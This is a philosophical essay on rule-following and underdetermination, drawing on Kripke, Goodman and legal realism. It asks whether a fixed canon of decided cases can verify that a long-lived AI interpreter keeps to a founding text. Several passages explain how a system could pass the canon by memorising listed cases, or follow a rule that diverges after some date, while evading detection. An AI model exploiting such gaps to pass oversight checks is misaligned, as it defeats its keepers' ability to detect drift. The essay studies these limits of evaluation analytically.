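# Why a Finite Canon of Decided Cases Does Not Fix the Rule an AI Interpreter Should Follow

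## The canon of decided cases and the many rules that fit it

Any finite list of decided cases fits many general rules, and rules that agree on every listed case can still give opposite answers about a case outside the list. This problem is called the underdetermination of rules by cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed it in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where a pupil learns to continue a series of numbers from a few examples. Nelson Goodman posed a version about prediction in the 1950s. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument, based on Wittgenstein's remarks, that nothing in a speaker's past settles what he means by a word. American lawyers had made much the same observation about court precedents by the 1930s.

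This problem bears on one way of keeping an AI system true to a text over a long time. The people who write a founding text, such as a constitution or a foundation's charter, might leave its application to an AI system that will outlast them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether institutions run by advanced AI could pursue fixed values for millions of years, treats storing those values as the easier part, since digital error correction could preserve the information almost indefinitely. Applying them is harder because a system that acts in a changing world has to keep learning, and new experience may shift its values if they consist of many scattered heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to. The report suggests remedies that include resetting systems to a well-tested state, consulting a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift, and having other AI systems re-test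 the ones in service.

A canon of reference rulings is a simple kind of re-test. The canon is a fixed, finite list of decided cases whose outcomes an interpreter must reproduce. An interpreter is whoever applies the founding text to new cases, here usually an AI system. While the text's authors are alive, or while people still trust the first interpreter, somebody records the facts and outcomes of some of that interpreter's rulings and closes the list. Every later version of the system then receives only the facts and must return the same outcomes. The keepers of the canon can repeat the test as often as they like, with little effort and without understanding how the system works inside.

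If a version fails, the keepers know that its reading differs from the old one on at least one case, but a pass does not prove that the reading of the text has not changed. A system could pass every time by looking up the listed cases and copying their outcomes, then bar or permit anything at all in other cases. Even two honest interpreters can agree on the whole canon and still follow different rules.

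### Four rulings about a park

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1958 essay. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. Hart thought it plainly covers automobiles, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Suppose the AI interpreter's founding text is only "No vehicles in the park". The interpreter has decided four cases, and the keepers of the canon have recorded five yes/no features of each. The last row of the table is a case nobody has ruled on.

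| Case | Motorised | Wheeled | On an emergency call | Carrying a person | City-owned | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: city bus with a passenger | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | barred |
| B: private, empty, tracked machine | yes | no | no | no | no | barred |
| C: ridden city hire bicycle | no | yes | no | yes | yes | admitted |
| D: city ambulance on call with a patient | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | admitted |
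| Test case: private powered wheelchair with its user | yes | yes | no | yes | no | none yet |

Cases that match on every recorded feature belong to the same type, so five yes/no features give 2^5 = 32 types. Anything that assigns an outcome to every possible case is a rule, even if it has no short statement in words. A rule that depends only on these five features assigns "barred" or "admitted" to each of the 32 types, so there are 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 such rules.

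The four rulings fill in four entries of the column and leave 28 open. Each open entry can go either way, so 2^28 (268,435,456) rules fit the entire canon. This is called underdetermination, meaning that the same decided cases fit several rules that give different results in other cases.

A vote among all the rules that fit the canon ends in a tie on every open type. Changing the entry for an open type from "barred" to "admitted" in any surviving rule gives another surviving rule, because no ruling in the canon concerns that type. This pairs each rule that bars the type with one that admits it, so exactly 134,217,728 rules bar it and the same number admit it.

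Most of these columns have no description shorter than the column itself, but some sensible rules bar the wheelchair and others admit it. "Bar whatever is motorised, unless it is on an emergency call" reproduces all four rulings and bars the wheelchair. "Bar whatever is motorised and not on an emergency call, unless it is privately owned and carrying a person" also reproduces all four, but admits the wheelchair. The second exception is odd, but the drafters might have wanted to stop the city's own fleet from taking short cuts across the grass and to keep out empty machines.

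On the five recorded features, the wheelchair is the same type as a private car with a driver: motorised, wheeled, not on an emergency call, carrying a person, and not city-owned. Any rule that uses only these features must therefore treat the two alike. Many people would want to keep the car out and let the wheelchair in, which requires a sixth feature, such as whether the thing is a mobility aid for someone who cannot easily walk. Adding that feature also increases the number of rules that fit the canon. There are now 64 types, and the four old rulings still settle four of them, which leaves 60 open and 2^60 rules that agree with the canon, more than a billion billion.

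Each ruling on a new type cuts the surviving rules in half, while a ruling on a type already in the canon removes none. With five features, it would take 28 more rulings, each on a new type, to leave a single rule, and by then no open types would remain for it to decide.

The canon also has some use as an alarm in the meantime. If a later version had changed its answer on a single type, and each of the 32 types were equally likely to be the one, the four rulings would have a 4 in 32 chance of exposing the change. Otherwise the keepers would see perfect agreement. Wider drift is easier to detect, but a change on four types picked at random would still escape notice about 57 per cent of the time.

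### The same observation about precedent

The legal realists, American jurists who doubted that rules alone decide cases, had already reached this point while attacking the theory that a precedent stands for a general rule from which, together with the facts, the decision follows by logic. Felix Cohen objected in 1931 that any finite set of decisions "can be subsumed under an infinite number of different general rules", so each new decision is a choice between rules that fit all the past ones but conflict about the present one. Bloustein (1964), in *Logic and Legal Realism*, quotes the remark as the general form of the realist argument before attacking it.

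The same is true of points on a graph. If a curve f(x) passes through n points, at positions x₁ to xₙ, then so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any number c, because the added term is zero at each of those positions. At any other position, c can be chosen to give the curve any height. Cohen's number is infinite because real cases have no fixed list of features, while the park's is large but finite because its keepers listed only five.

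Max Radin, another realist, took his example from *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which the New York Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against a car manufacturer after a defective wheel injured a man who had bought the car from a dealer. Radin listed four rules from which the decision follows equally well. Depending on the rule, a manufacturer is liable to the user for products that are obviously and necessarily dangerous, for products that are potentially dangerous if badly made, for any product that could possibly cause injury, or for every product. Twenty years later, a coffee urn with a faulty handle scalded a caterer whose employer, a social organisation, had bought the urn. The narrowest of Radin's rules hardly covers a coffee urn, but the broader ones do. The court cited *MacPherson* and found for the caterer, but the facts and outcome of the earlier case did not determine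 how broad a rule it should apply.

Julius Stone wrote in 1946 that if a case has ten distinguishable facts, as many general propositions explain the decision as there are combinations of those facts. His count differs from the one above because he was counting statements of the form "whatever shares these features with the old case gets the same outcome", which may leave other cases undecided. In the park example, the bus has five recorded features, which give 32 combinations, including the empty one, which would bar everything. The interpreter admitted the bicycle, which differs from the bus only in having no motor, and the ambulance, which differs only in being on call. Any surviving proposition must therefore include both that the bus was motorised and that it was not on an emergency call. Eight combinations meet this condition. Four of them also include city ownership and so do not cover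 the private wheelchair, and the other four bar it.

Bloustein thought the realists had drawn the wrong conclusion from something true, because they had confused a logical reason with a logically necessary one. Suppose that a week after *MacPherson* a man called MacDougal had suffered the same accident in the same kind of car. A court could uphold the first claim and reject the second without contradiction, on the ground that the precedent protects only people named MacPherson. No lawyer would take that seriously, because the rule that a plaintiff's name is irrelevant is as firm as any in law. Bloustein argued that only a few of the many logically possible rules are legally possible, because the court's published opinion, its other decisions and general legal principles narrow the choice.

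He is surely right about lawyers, and the park example shows how much such narrowing can achieve. If we add the principle that ownership never matters, four features remain, which give 16 types. The canon settles four of these, so the number of rules that agree with it falls from 268,435,456 to 4,096. The wheelchair is now the same type as the city bus, so all 4,096 rules bar it.

But none of the four rulings in the canon contains the principle about ownership, and the rule with the exception for private, occupied machines violates that principle while agreeing with all four. Human judges learn principles of this kind through shared training, mostly without anybody stating them. The keepers hoped the test would help show whether an AI interpreter shares them. Bloustein also admitted that he could give no precise criteria for what makes a rule legally possible, so the keepers have no definition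 to add to the list.

### What the problem is, and two things it resembles

The counts above concern the evidential question of how someone with the canon could tell which rule the authors meant, or which rule the system has learned. So far, the canon alone is not enough to answer it. The constitutive question is what makes it true that the authors meant one rule rather than another, when they never thought about powered wheelchairs at all. That question would remain even for someone who knew everything about the authors.

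Kripke's argument is constitutive, at least on the usual reading. His sceptic asks a man who has never added numbers as large as 57 what fact makes it true that by "plus" he meant addition and not quus, a function that equals addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the man a faultless memory and access to every fact about his own mind and behaviour. If the man still cannot point to a fact that singles out addition, the sceptic infers that no such fact exists. Because the sceptic grants this much, Paul Boghossian and others separate the argument from ordinary doubts about knowledge, though Hannah Ginsborg has disputed the separation.

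For a machine, what it will do and what the text requires are clearly separate questions. If engineers could print the park system's answer for each of the 32 types, the printout would record its dispositions, meaning what it would answer if asked, including in cases never put to it. Nobody would have to guess what the system will do with the wheelchair, but the printout would not show whether barring the wheelchair is a mistake or what the text requires. To determine that, one needs to know what the authors meant and what makes it true that they meant it.

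The arithmetic also does not rule out a fact of the matter about which rule is correct. A person can accept that 268,435,456 rules fit the canon and still maintain that the authors had exactly one of them in mind. To conclude that nothing singles out a rule, a sceptic has to argue that everything else one might appeal to, from the simplicity of a rule to the habits of a community, also fails to do so.

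Underdetermination is also different from vagueness. The word "vehicle" is vague because competent speakers agree that a car is one but hesitate over roller skates. Hart's example was chiefly about this, and he described general words as having a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. The five features of the park canon, however, are yes/no questions with no borderline cases, and the four rulings still leave 28 types open. For example, a rule that admits a private car with its driver can agree with all four rulings, even though the car is Hart's clearest example of a vehicle. A speaker of English who reads the founding text will bar the car, but she relies on her understanding of the text to do so, and the canon was supposed to check that understanding in the AI system.

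Lawyers use "indeterminacy" in a different sense. Arulanantham (1998), in *Breaking the Rules?*, a study of what the realists' successors made of Wittgenstein, calls the law indeterminate if a judge who has all the facts and applies the right rules could still justify more than one result. Each of the 268,435,456 rules for the park is determinate in that sense, since it gives one answer for every type, but the canon leaves open which of them is in force. The worry behind both problems is much the same, however. Theorists who value determinacy want legal rules to restrain the arbitrary power of judges, and the keepers of a canon want the old rulings to restrain an interpreter that they may not be able to question or replace.

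Scholars dispute how far a puzzle about adding numbers applies to reading legal texts. Arulanantham holds that Wittgenstein did not think rules indeterminate, and that his examples come from elementary arithmetic and everyday speech. On this view, Wittgenstein's criticism that correct use cannot rest on rules alone applies to any practice in which rules are supposed to generate the correct answers, including law. But his positive account of how people still get things right relies on particular features of mathematics and ordinary language, and Arulanantham doubts that law shares them.

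## The sceptical view: nothing in past rulings fixes the rule

Kripke's example was addition, a rule that nobody thinks is vague. Most people accept that "vehicle" is vague and that a judge sometimes has to choose what it covers, but hardly anyone thinks a person who has learned to add has a choice about 68 + 57. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing in the person's past settles even the answer to that sum. If the sceptic is right, the keepers of a canon cannot solve the problem by adding more rulings.

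### 68 + 57

Take again the man who has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums. Someone asks him for 68 + 57 and he answers 125. He is right about the numbers. He also believes that 125 is the answer that fits what he has always meant by "plus", and the sceptic attacks only this belief about his own word. Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, he has always meant quus:

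x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

So 12 quus 10 is 22 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. On this suggestion, the man's arithmetic is correct but he has misread his own past usage, perhaps in a fit of temporary madness, and to keep using "plus" as he always has, he ought to answer 5.

Kripke calls this suggestion wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. Kripke requires that fact to determine that the man meant addition and no other function. It must also show why the man ought to answer 125, so that his reply is more than a "leap in the dark". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the man may cite private experiences as well as outward behaviour.

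His past sums do not show which of the two functions he was following, because they all involved numbers below 57, where the functions agree. He will object that he never guessed the rule from a list of sums, but was taught a method.

### Reading the instructions

Suppose the method was to count out a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic asks what the man meant by "count". The man has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps he meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. If the man explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can ask what he meant by those.

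Wittgenstein had made the general point in section 198 of the *Investigations* that an interpretation hangs in the air along with what it interprets, and so cannot support it. In section 201 he states the resulting paradox: any course of action accords with a given rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so it no longer means anything to speak of accord or conflict.

Kripke says in a footnote that the sceptical problem does not come from having too few examples, which matters a good deal for a canon of decided cases. Pannier (2000), in *D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy*, reconstructs the argument line by line and puts this footnote at the centre. Suppose the man had considered every sum, including 68 + 57, and had told himself to answer 125 if anyone asked for it. The sceptic could give that instruction a deviant reading too. Kripke mentions the finite number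 of past sums, or the fact that 68 + 57 is new, at least ten times, but Pannier concludes that the argument needs neither assumption.

The paradox therefore differs from the counting problem in the park, where only one rule survives once the keepers have decided all 32 types. Kripke's sceptic would be no less confident at that point than at the beginning.

### What the man would have said

Perhaps the missing fact is that the man was disposed to answer 125, not 5, long before anyone asked. Kripke raises three objections to this proposal.

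A person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for him to have any disposition about them, and gives 5 for all larger ones. Everything he would ever say then fits both functions. We can't rule out quus by appealing to what he would say if he had a bigger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what such a being would say unless we stipulate that it goes on adding, which is the point at issue.

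Dispositions also include mistakes. Some people regularly forget to carry in long sums. If people meant whatever function matched their answers, someone who reliably forgot to carry would never make a mistake, because he would be computing some other function correctly. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But to sort his answers into correct ones and mistakes, we must already know which function he means.

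Even a complete and error-free set of dispositions would leave open whether an answer is justified. Yablon, in *Law and Metaphysics* (1987), a review of Kripke's book for lawyers, illustrates this with the question "57 * 68 = ?", where the star stands for no operation at all. He answers 12. Something in his background presumably disposed him to say so, and a good enough psychologist might have predicted it, but 12 is not correct because the question has no correct answer. So a disposition to give an answer does not make it correct, and the man's disposition to say 125 may explain his answer without justifying it.

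These objections vary in strength. The objections from finitude and from error assume only that whatever constitutes meaning must at least divide correct uses of a word from incorrect ones, which most philosophers accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The claim that meaning also tells people what they *ought* to say is much more contested, and Boghossian's later work criticises it. Defenders of dispositions can also point out that physicists describe how bodies would move without friction. An account of adding might idealise in the same way, provided that someone can describe the ideal conditions without mentioning addition.

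Kripke also rejects other candidates. A special feeling that came with the word "plus" would not determine the answer to 68 + 57, any more than a headache would, and a mental picture would need interpreting just as a sentence does. He also rejects the idea that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that nothing else explains, but this idea is harder to dismiss, and many philosophers still hold a version of it.

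After rejecting every candidate, the sceptic concludes that no fact about the man made it true that he meant addition. The same reasoning applies to what he means now and to every other word, so "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and, on Wittgenstein's behalf, offers a way to live with the argument by appealing to the speaker's community.

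### The same steps in the park

The interpreter of "No vehicles in the park" faces the same challenge as the man. It proposes to bar the private powered wheelchair because, it says, it is applying "vehicle" as it always has. The sceptic suggests that it has always used "vehicle" in a way that leaves out anything privately owned with a person aboard, so consistency requires it to let the wheelchair in.

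The four rulings do not refute the sceptic, because none of them concerned a private machine with somebody aboard. Suppose the keepers had also recorded reasons, and the first interpreter had written that it barred the bus because motor vehicles endanger people on foot. That reason would be useful, but the sceptic would ask whether "endanger" had ever covered a slow machine steered by its only passenger, and what in the earlier uses of the word settled the question. Lawyers often respond with a maxim such as "words bear their ordinary meaning", but judges have applied the maxim in only finitely many cases, and they argue about what is ordinary.

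The interpreter could next appeal to its dispositions and point to the engineers' printout for all 32 types. But those types only cover combinations of five features, whereas real cases also differ in weather, date, colour and much else that may affect the system's rulings. The printout would also include the system's faults. If a training error had led it to admit every private car with a driver, that entry would look like any other, and identifying it as an error would require a standard from outside the printout. Even without faults, the printout would only predict the system's rulings.

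Yablon notes that some respectable theories of judging have the same form as the appeal to dispositions. They defend a judge's decision in a novel case by citing her neutrality, rationality and deference to precedent. He thinks Kripke's argument rules out only the claim that her decision is the correct response to a rule somebody laid down beforehand. We may still value these habits for their own sake, or agree to treat whatever a judge with such habits decides as correct. Keepers who chose their canon because they trusted the first interpreter's care and fairness are in much the same position. The canon's rulings may deserve respect even if they do not record the text's one true application.

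Suppose the keepers decide all 32 types and write the rulings down. The sceptic can still ask whether "admitted" in the wheelchair's entry meant admitted on every day or only on days before today. In practice the keepers will ignore him, since they only have to compare the word on the old record with the word the new system returns.

### How lawyers used the argument

Several American legal scholars drew on this material in the 1980s to argue that legal rules do not decide cases. In a 1983 article, Mark Tushnet took Wittgenstein's example of a simple mathematical rule, by way of the philosopher Peter Winch, and applied it to judges. He argued that several principles would justify the result of any first case, so a later court can always choose among them. On Arulanantham's account, Tushnet thought that American judges could rule that the Constitution requires socialism, and that their socialisation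 stops them.

Arulanantham illustrates the doubt with the rule that two signatures make a will valid. The earlier cases are also consistent with the rule "two signatures, unless the heir did wrong to gain the inheritance", or "two signatures until the age of electronic signatures, and then three".

The first of these exceptions resembles what a New York court did in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). A man had murdered his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the will. The court conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave him the property, but refused it to him on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. Two judges dissented. The rule "valid wills are carried out, unless the heir killed the testator" looks much like quus. It fits the earlier cases, in which no heir had killed anyone, and departs from the plain rule only in a situation they did not cover. Yet most people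 think the court decided rightly. In arithmetic such a rule is only a philosopher's example, but in law it is sometimes the better reading of earlier cases. An interpreter of a founding text therefore cannot dismiss every exception that the canon does not mention.

Yablon used Kripke to settle a dispute between Ronald Dworkin and Stanley Fish. Dworkin had compared judges to novelists writing a chain novel, each more constrained than the last by the chapters already written. Fish replied that every writer in the chain remains free. Yablon asks us to continue a series that begins 2, 4. Both 6 and 8 are plausible, since the rule may be to add two or to double. After 2, 4, 6, 8 nearly everyone says 10, and examiners are so confident of this answer that they use such questions to measure mathematical aptitude. But the rule might have been to add 2 until reaching 8 and then to add 151, which makes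 the next number 159.

Yablon says that Dworkin is right about how judges behave, because more precedents make their responses more predictable, but that Fish is right that no number of precedents justifies the next response. He calls this lack of justification "Kripkean indeterminacy". He calls a rule causally indeterminate when competent people do not arrive at a definite answer. Addition is indeterminate in Kripke's sense but causally determinate. "Dress appropriately" may be causally determinate at one gathering and indeterminate at another.

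Anthony D'Amato's "Pragmatic Indeterminacy" (1990) made the boldest use of Kripke's argument. As Pannier reconstructs it, D'Amato argues that either some legal outcomes are correct and others incorrect, or all are equally correct. The first option requires words to have a determinate core of meaning that nobody can reasonably dispute. D'Amato says Kripke has shown that no amount of past use of a word justifies any particular use of it now. A person asked for 68 + 57 may therefore answer 2,381 and claim to have been following quaddition. D'Amato concludes that words have no such core and that the law never requires one result over another.

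Pannier imagines an executioner whose prisoner asks whether the law really requires his death. On D'Amato's view, the honest answer is that the law never requires anything. But D'Amato also writes that experienced practitioners know "you can win cases even though the law is clearly against you". Pannier reads this as a different and much milder thesis, that trials can go wrong. The two claims seem incompatible, since the law cannot be clearly against anyone if every outcome is equally correct.

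### Arvan's version for AI systems

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a related argument about AI in the journal *AI and Society*, drawing on Goodman as well as Kripke. Engineers infer what a large language model has learned from its outputs and internal activity, and they can make only finitely many observations. Arvan holds that for every aligned function that fits the observations, meaning one that behaves as people want, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well. Some of these match the aligned function until some future time or condition and then diverge.

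His claim about numbers is correct, and a canon makes it easy to check. For each future year, there is a rule that matches the one the authors intended for the park until that year and reverses every answer from then on. There are infinitely many such rules, and each reproduces the whole canon today. The keepers cannot rule them out by adding cases, even if they cover all 32 types, because the rules differ in how they respond to the date, which is not a recorded feature. So, however long the canon is, passing the test never proves that a system follows the intended rule. Repeating the test each year helps only a little, because it can expose a system that reverses its answers on the listed cases only after the reversal has begun.

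Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is. This does not follow from there being infinitely many misaligned rules. A probability requires a weight for each rule, and infinitely many rules cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to more than one. Someone could give the intended rule 99 per cent, the first rival half of one per cent, the next a quarter of one per cent, and so on without end. The system would then almost certainly be aligned, even though there would still be infinitely many misaligned rules. With other weights, alignment would be extremely unlikely.

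With only 32 types of case, the number of possible rules is finite, so they can all be given equal weight. But then the rules that fit the canon are evenly split on every type it leaves open, and nobody could learn anything about those types from decided cases. Anyone who expects the next case to go like the earlier ones is therefore not weighting the rules equally.

The important question is which rules a system trained in a given way tends to acquire, and the number of possible rules does not settle it. We would bet heavily against a human pupil having learned quus. The bet may be riskier with a machine that learned differently from a child, but only experiments can show by how much.

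### Four replies to the sceptic

The quickest reply to Kripke's sceptic is that he refutes himself. Pannier takes the sceptic to conclude that using language is impossible. But stating that conclusion requires language, and following the argument requires understanding some words. Kripke himself calls the conclusion "self-defeating". Pannier thinks this shows that the conclusion is false but not where the argument goes wrong, and finding the faulty step is what makes a paradox worth studying.

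The sceptic could retreat to the conditional claim that there would be no such thing as meaning if meaning had to consist of the kind of facts he demands. Pannier objects that Kripke does not qualify the paradox in this way. But Kripke's solution begins by giving up the demand for such facts, so the conditional version seems closer to his final position. Arulanantham complains that every legal scholar he has come across wrongly reads Kripke as endorsing scepticism.

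The charge is more damaging to D'Amato, who does keep the conclusion. He says that the word "indeterminate" has no bounded meaning either, but a thesis without a meaning cannot be true. A lawyer could consistently doubt legal rules while leaving everyday words alone. But Kripke's argument applies to everyday words too, so the lawyer must explain why whatever answers the doubt about them does not also answer it for statutes. Arulanantham thinks the explanation is that ordinary language has special features that law lacks.

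In his rebuttal, Pannier accepts most of the argument but denies one step. In his example, a woman who has often looked at her left hand and called it a human hand does so again in her living room at half past ten on the morning of 17 March 1998. A sceptic proposes that by "human hand" she has always meant a human hand, except in that room at that minute, when the phrase applies only to any giraffe present. Pannier grants that she could now read any description of her past uses in this way, but denies that they therefore give her no reason to call the thing a hand. She remembers applying the phrase to hands. She could announce that she had tied it to the giraffe condition, but "that wouldn't make it so". He also argues that to recognise something as a hand is already to judge that anything essentially similar would count as one too, then or later.

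Pannier is right that a person can misdescribe her act without changing what the act was. His argument is weak where it relies on the phrase "essentially similar". Every hand she has ever seen had both the property of being a human hand and the contrived property with the giraffe clause, which Pannier treats as one she might have chosen. The sceptic asks what made her past acts a grasp of the first property rather than the second. Pannier relies on a realist theory, on which properties exist independently of minds and language, and says he will not defend it there. Even if that theory is true, it shows only that both properties exist, not which of them she grasped.

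A remark in one of Pannier's footnotes seems more promising. The sceptic has to assume that speakers remember the words they used, since otherwise there would be nothing to reinterpret. But recognising today's "human hand" as the same phrase as yesterday's already means recognising a new instance of a familiar kind. If the sceptic accepts that people can do this with words, he needs a reason to deny that they can do it with hands. The keepers of a canon use the same ability whenever they check that the new system's "barred" matches the old system's.

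Even if Pannier's reply succeeded completely, it would help the keepers little. It would show that there was a fact about what the authors meant by "vehicle", and that they could recall it. But a later version of the system receives only the facts and outcomes of the listed cases, so the reply would settle the constitutive question of whether there was such a fact, but not the evidential question of how the later version could know it.

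The legal scholars Brian Langille and Andrei Marmor argue instead that the sceptics have misread Wittgenstein. As Arulanantham reports the argument, Wittgenstein took for granted that people communicate and do sums without trouble, and he was attacking the view that a rule applies to cases only through an interpretation. That view does lead to a regress, but people plainly do follow rules, so the view must be wrong. Critics of Kripke's reading point to the second paragraph of section 201, which says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding and that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation". This grasp is seen in what people call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. Marmor holds that learning a rule means mastering a technique.

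This reply stops the regress for adders because they share a technique. It does the same for the park rule only if there is an established technique for applying the text to new machines and the AI system has acquired it. Arulanantham finds that neither Langille nor Marmor works out how the reply would operate in law. The reply does correct the sceptical lawyers' view that every application of a rule is a choice among readings. Someone who turns a bus away from the park gate does not experience this as a choice, and on this account there need be no reading to choose.

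The last reply is that the argument proves too much, because it applies equally to addition, and no one has stopped trusting addition. Yablon says that a teacher who marks 57 + 68 = 5 as wrong is not being unjust to the pupil, and that indeterminacy shared by all rules is no objection to legal rules in particular. The argument also cannot help anyone choose between canons. Keepers would rightly prefer 28 well-chosen rulings to four, but the sceptic has no reason to prefer either list, because neither justifies the next ruling.

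This reply is strong against D'Amato, and against anyone who cites Kripke to show that a court or a canon is illegitimate. It does not answer the more modest complaint that finitely many cases fit many rules. A schoolchild's past sums also fit many rules, but people trust addition because everyone who has learned it gives the same answers to new sums. Yablon would call that causal determinacy. The keepers have no such record of agreement about wheelchairs, and they cannot assume that an AI system agreeing with them on four cases will agree on the fifth.

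### What the sceptic says of the wheelchair

The sceptic holds that barring the wheelchair and admitting it each accord with the four old rulings on some reading of them and conflict with them on another, and he recommends neither. He thinks nothing in the first interpreter's rulings, reasons, thoughts or dispositions makes any one reading right. If the first interpreter would have admitted the wheelchair and its successor bars it, the keepers may regret the difference, but on the sceptic's view neither system has made a mistake about the text. He would say the same of the private car with its driver, and even of the city bus if it came back. The only difference he has to allow is practical, because the keepers have an old ruling on the bus to compare with a new one, but none on the wheelchair.

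## The view that the simplest rule is the right one

Kripke's sceptic treats addition and quus as equally good interpretations, but hardly anyone else does. Quus has a second clause, and nothing in the man's life seems to require it. Scientists routinely reject extra clauses of this kind. For example, they usually prefer a smooth curve to the other curves that pass through the same measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity quotes the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who argued that if chemists could do without phlogiston, a substance once invoked to explain burning, then it almost certainly did not exist. The keepers of a canon could likewise follow the simplest rule that reproduces every ruling.

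People who hold this view would need a way to measure simplicity and a reason to think that the authors meant the simplest rule. Goodman showed how hard it is to measure simplicity.

### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and we take this as support for "all emeralds are green". In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman constructed a rival hypothesis, "all emeralds are grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date, say 1 January 2050, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so the same stones support both hypotheses equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before 2050 are blue.

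The grue example does not require any emerald to change colour, though people often misread it as a prediction that emeralds will. A grue emerald examined in 2030 is green and can stay green for ever, while one still in the ground in 2050 is blue and may always have been blue.

Whether a predicate mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t just in case they are blue, and to all other things just in case they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would learn "green" as a word that applies to things examined before t just in case they are grue, and to other things just in case they are bleen. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so for her "green" is the word that mentions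 a date.

Norton (2004) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this symmetry is the only new thing in the riddle. David Hume had already pointed out that the fact that bread has nourished us so far does not guarantee that it will continue to. Goodman's symmetry poses a worse problem, because any formal merit of "green" has a counterpart in "grue". For example, if we say that green emeralds examined in 2049 and 2051 are the same colour while grue ones differ, a speaker who uses "grue" can define her own word "same" so that the grue stones match and the green ones do not.

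Norton thinks the symmetry also defeats the argument. Physicists often meet two descriptions that translate into each other term by term. Adding a constant to a gravitational potential changes every number, but the planets move as before, so physicists count the two as descriptions of one field. Norton argues that if somebody replaced every term in our science with a grue-like counterpart, we would have strong reason to think she was stating the same facts in another notation. In ordinary cases the symmetry fails because other facts distinguish the two hypotheses. For example, an emerald gets its colour from traces of metal in the crystal, which do not depend on when somebody first looks at the stone.

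### A park rule with a date in it

The same riddle arises for the park. An interpreter might use the word "motal", which applies to whatever has a motor until the end of 2049 and to whatever has none from then on. Its partner, "pedor", applies at any time to whatever is not motal. The rule "bar whatever is motal and not on an emergency call" reproduces all four rulings, and until the end of 2049 it also bars the private car and the wheelchair. From 2050 it admits the car, the wheelchair and the city bus, bars the hire bicycle, and still admits ambulances on call.

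An interpreter that thinks in terms of "motal" and "pedor" applies a single rule throughout, without exceptions. If the keepers complain in 2050 that it has changed its mind, it can reply that they have changed theirs, since their word "motorised" means motal before 2050 and pedor afterwards.

Norton's remedy carries over only in part. A bus weighs as much in 2051 as in 2049 and is as dangerous to someone on foot, so a rule against dangerous machines does not need to mention the date. But these facts about buses do not show that the text forbids dangerous machines, and whoever writes a rule can put a date in it. Anyone who wants to exclude the motal rule as less simple has to say why "motorised" is a simpler word than "motal". Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed at least three standards of simplicity.

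### Entrenched words

Goodman's own answer depends on how people have used the two words in the past. People project a predicate when they generalise with it from examined cases to unexamined ones. They have projected "green" far more often than "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about other cases, Goodman rejects the one with the less entrenched predicate. He relies on how often people have projected a predicate, not on how often those projections succeeded, because until 2050 any successful prediction using "green" would succeed equally well with "grue".

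Entrenchment rules out "motal" because traffic rules and insurance contracts have long used "motorised" and never "motal". It also explains why nobody has to consider every rule that fits the canon. No human judge does so in practice.

Entrenchment is less help when the competing words are all in common use. "Motorised", "motor vehicle" and "mobility aid" are ordinary terms, and their records of past use do not obviously settle which of them the park rule is about. A text that lasts for centuries also raises the question of whose record counts, since its authors' words may fall out of use. Suppose an AI interpreter issues nearly all the rulings and each new version learns from the previous version's rulings. The words it projects to new cases then become entrenched because it projects them. If its vocabulary had drifted from the authors', entrenchment would by then favour the drift.

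### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis looked for a standard that does not depend on what people have said. He held that some properties, such as having unit electric charge, mark real similarities among things, and he called these perfectly natural. Others, like being grue, lump together things that are not alike. Properties in between are more or less natural, and in later work he ranked them roughly by how long a chain of definitions connects them to the perfectly natural ones.

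Lewis used this idea to answer Kripke. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Neither is perfectly natural, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", so it is a less eligible thing to intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory behind this remark is that the best interpretation of a speaker determines what her words mean. Among the interpretations that fit her use of the words, the best is the one that assigns them the most natural meanings.

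On this theory, the motal rule is wrong for the same reason as quus. "Motorised before 2050 or unmotorised afterwards" is more complex than "motorised" because it adds a disjunction, and it would still be more complex even if everybody used the word "motal". A speaker who grew up with "grue" would also have to accept this ranking, because it depends on how things resemble one another.

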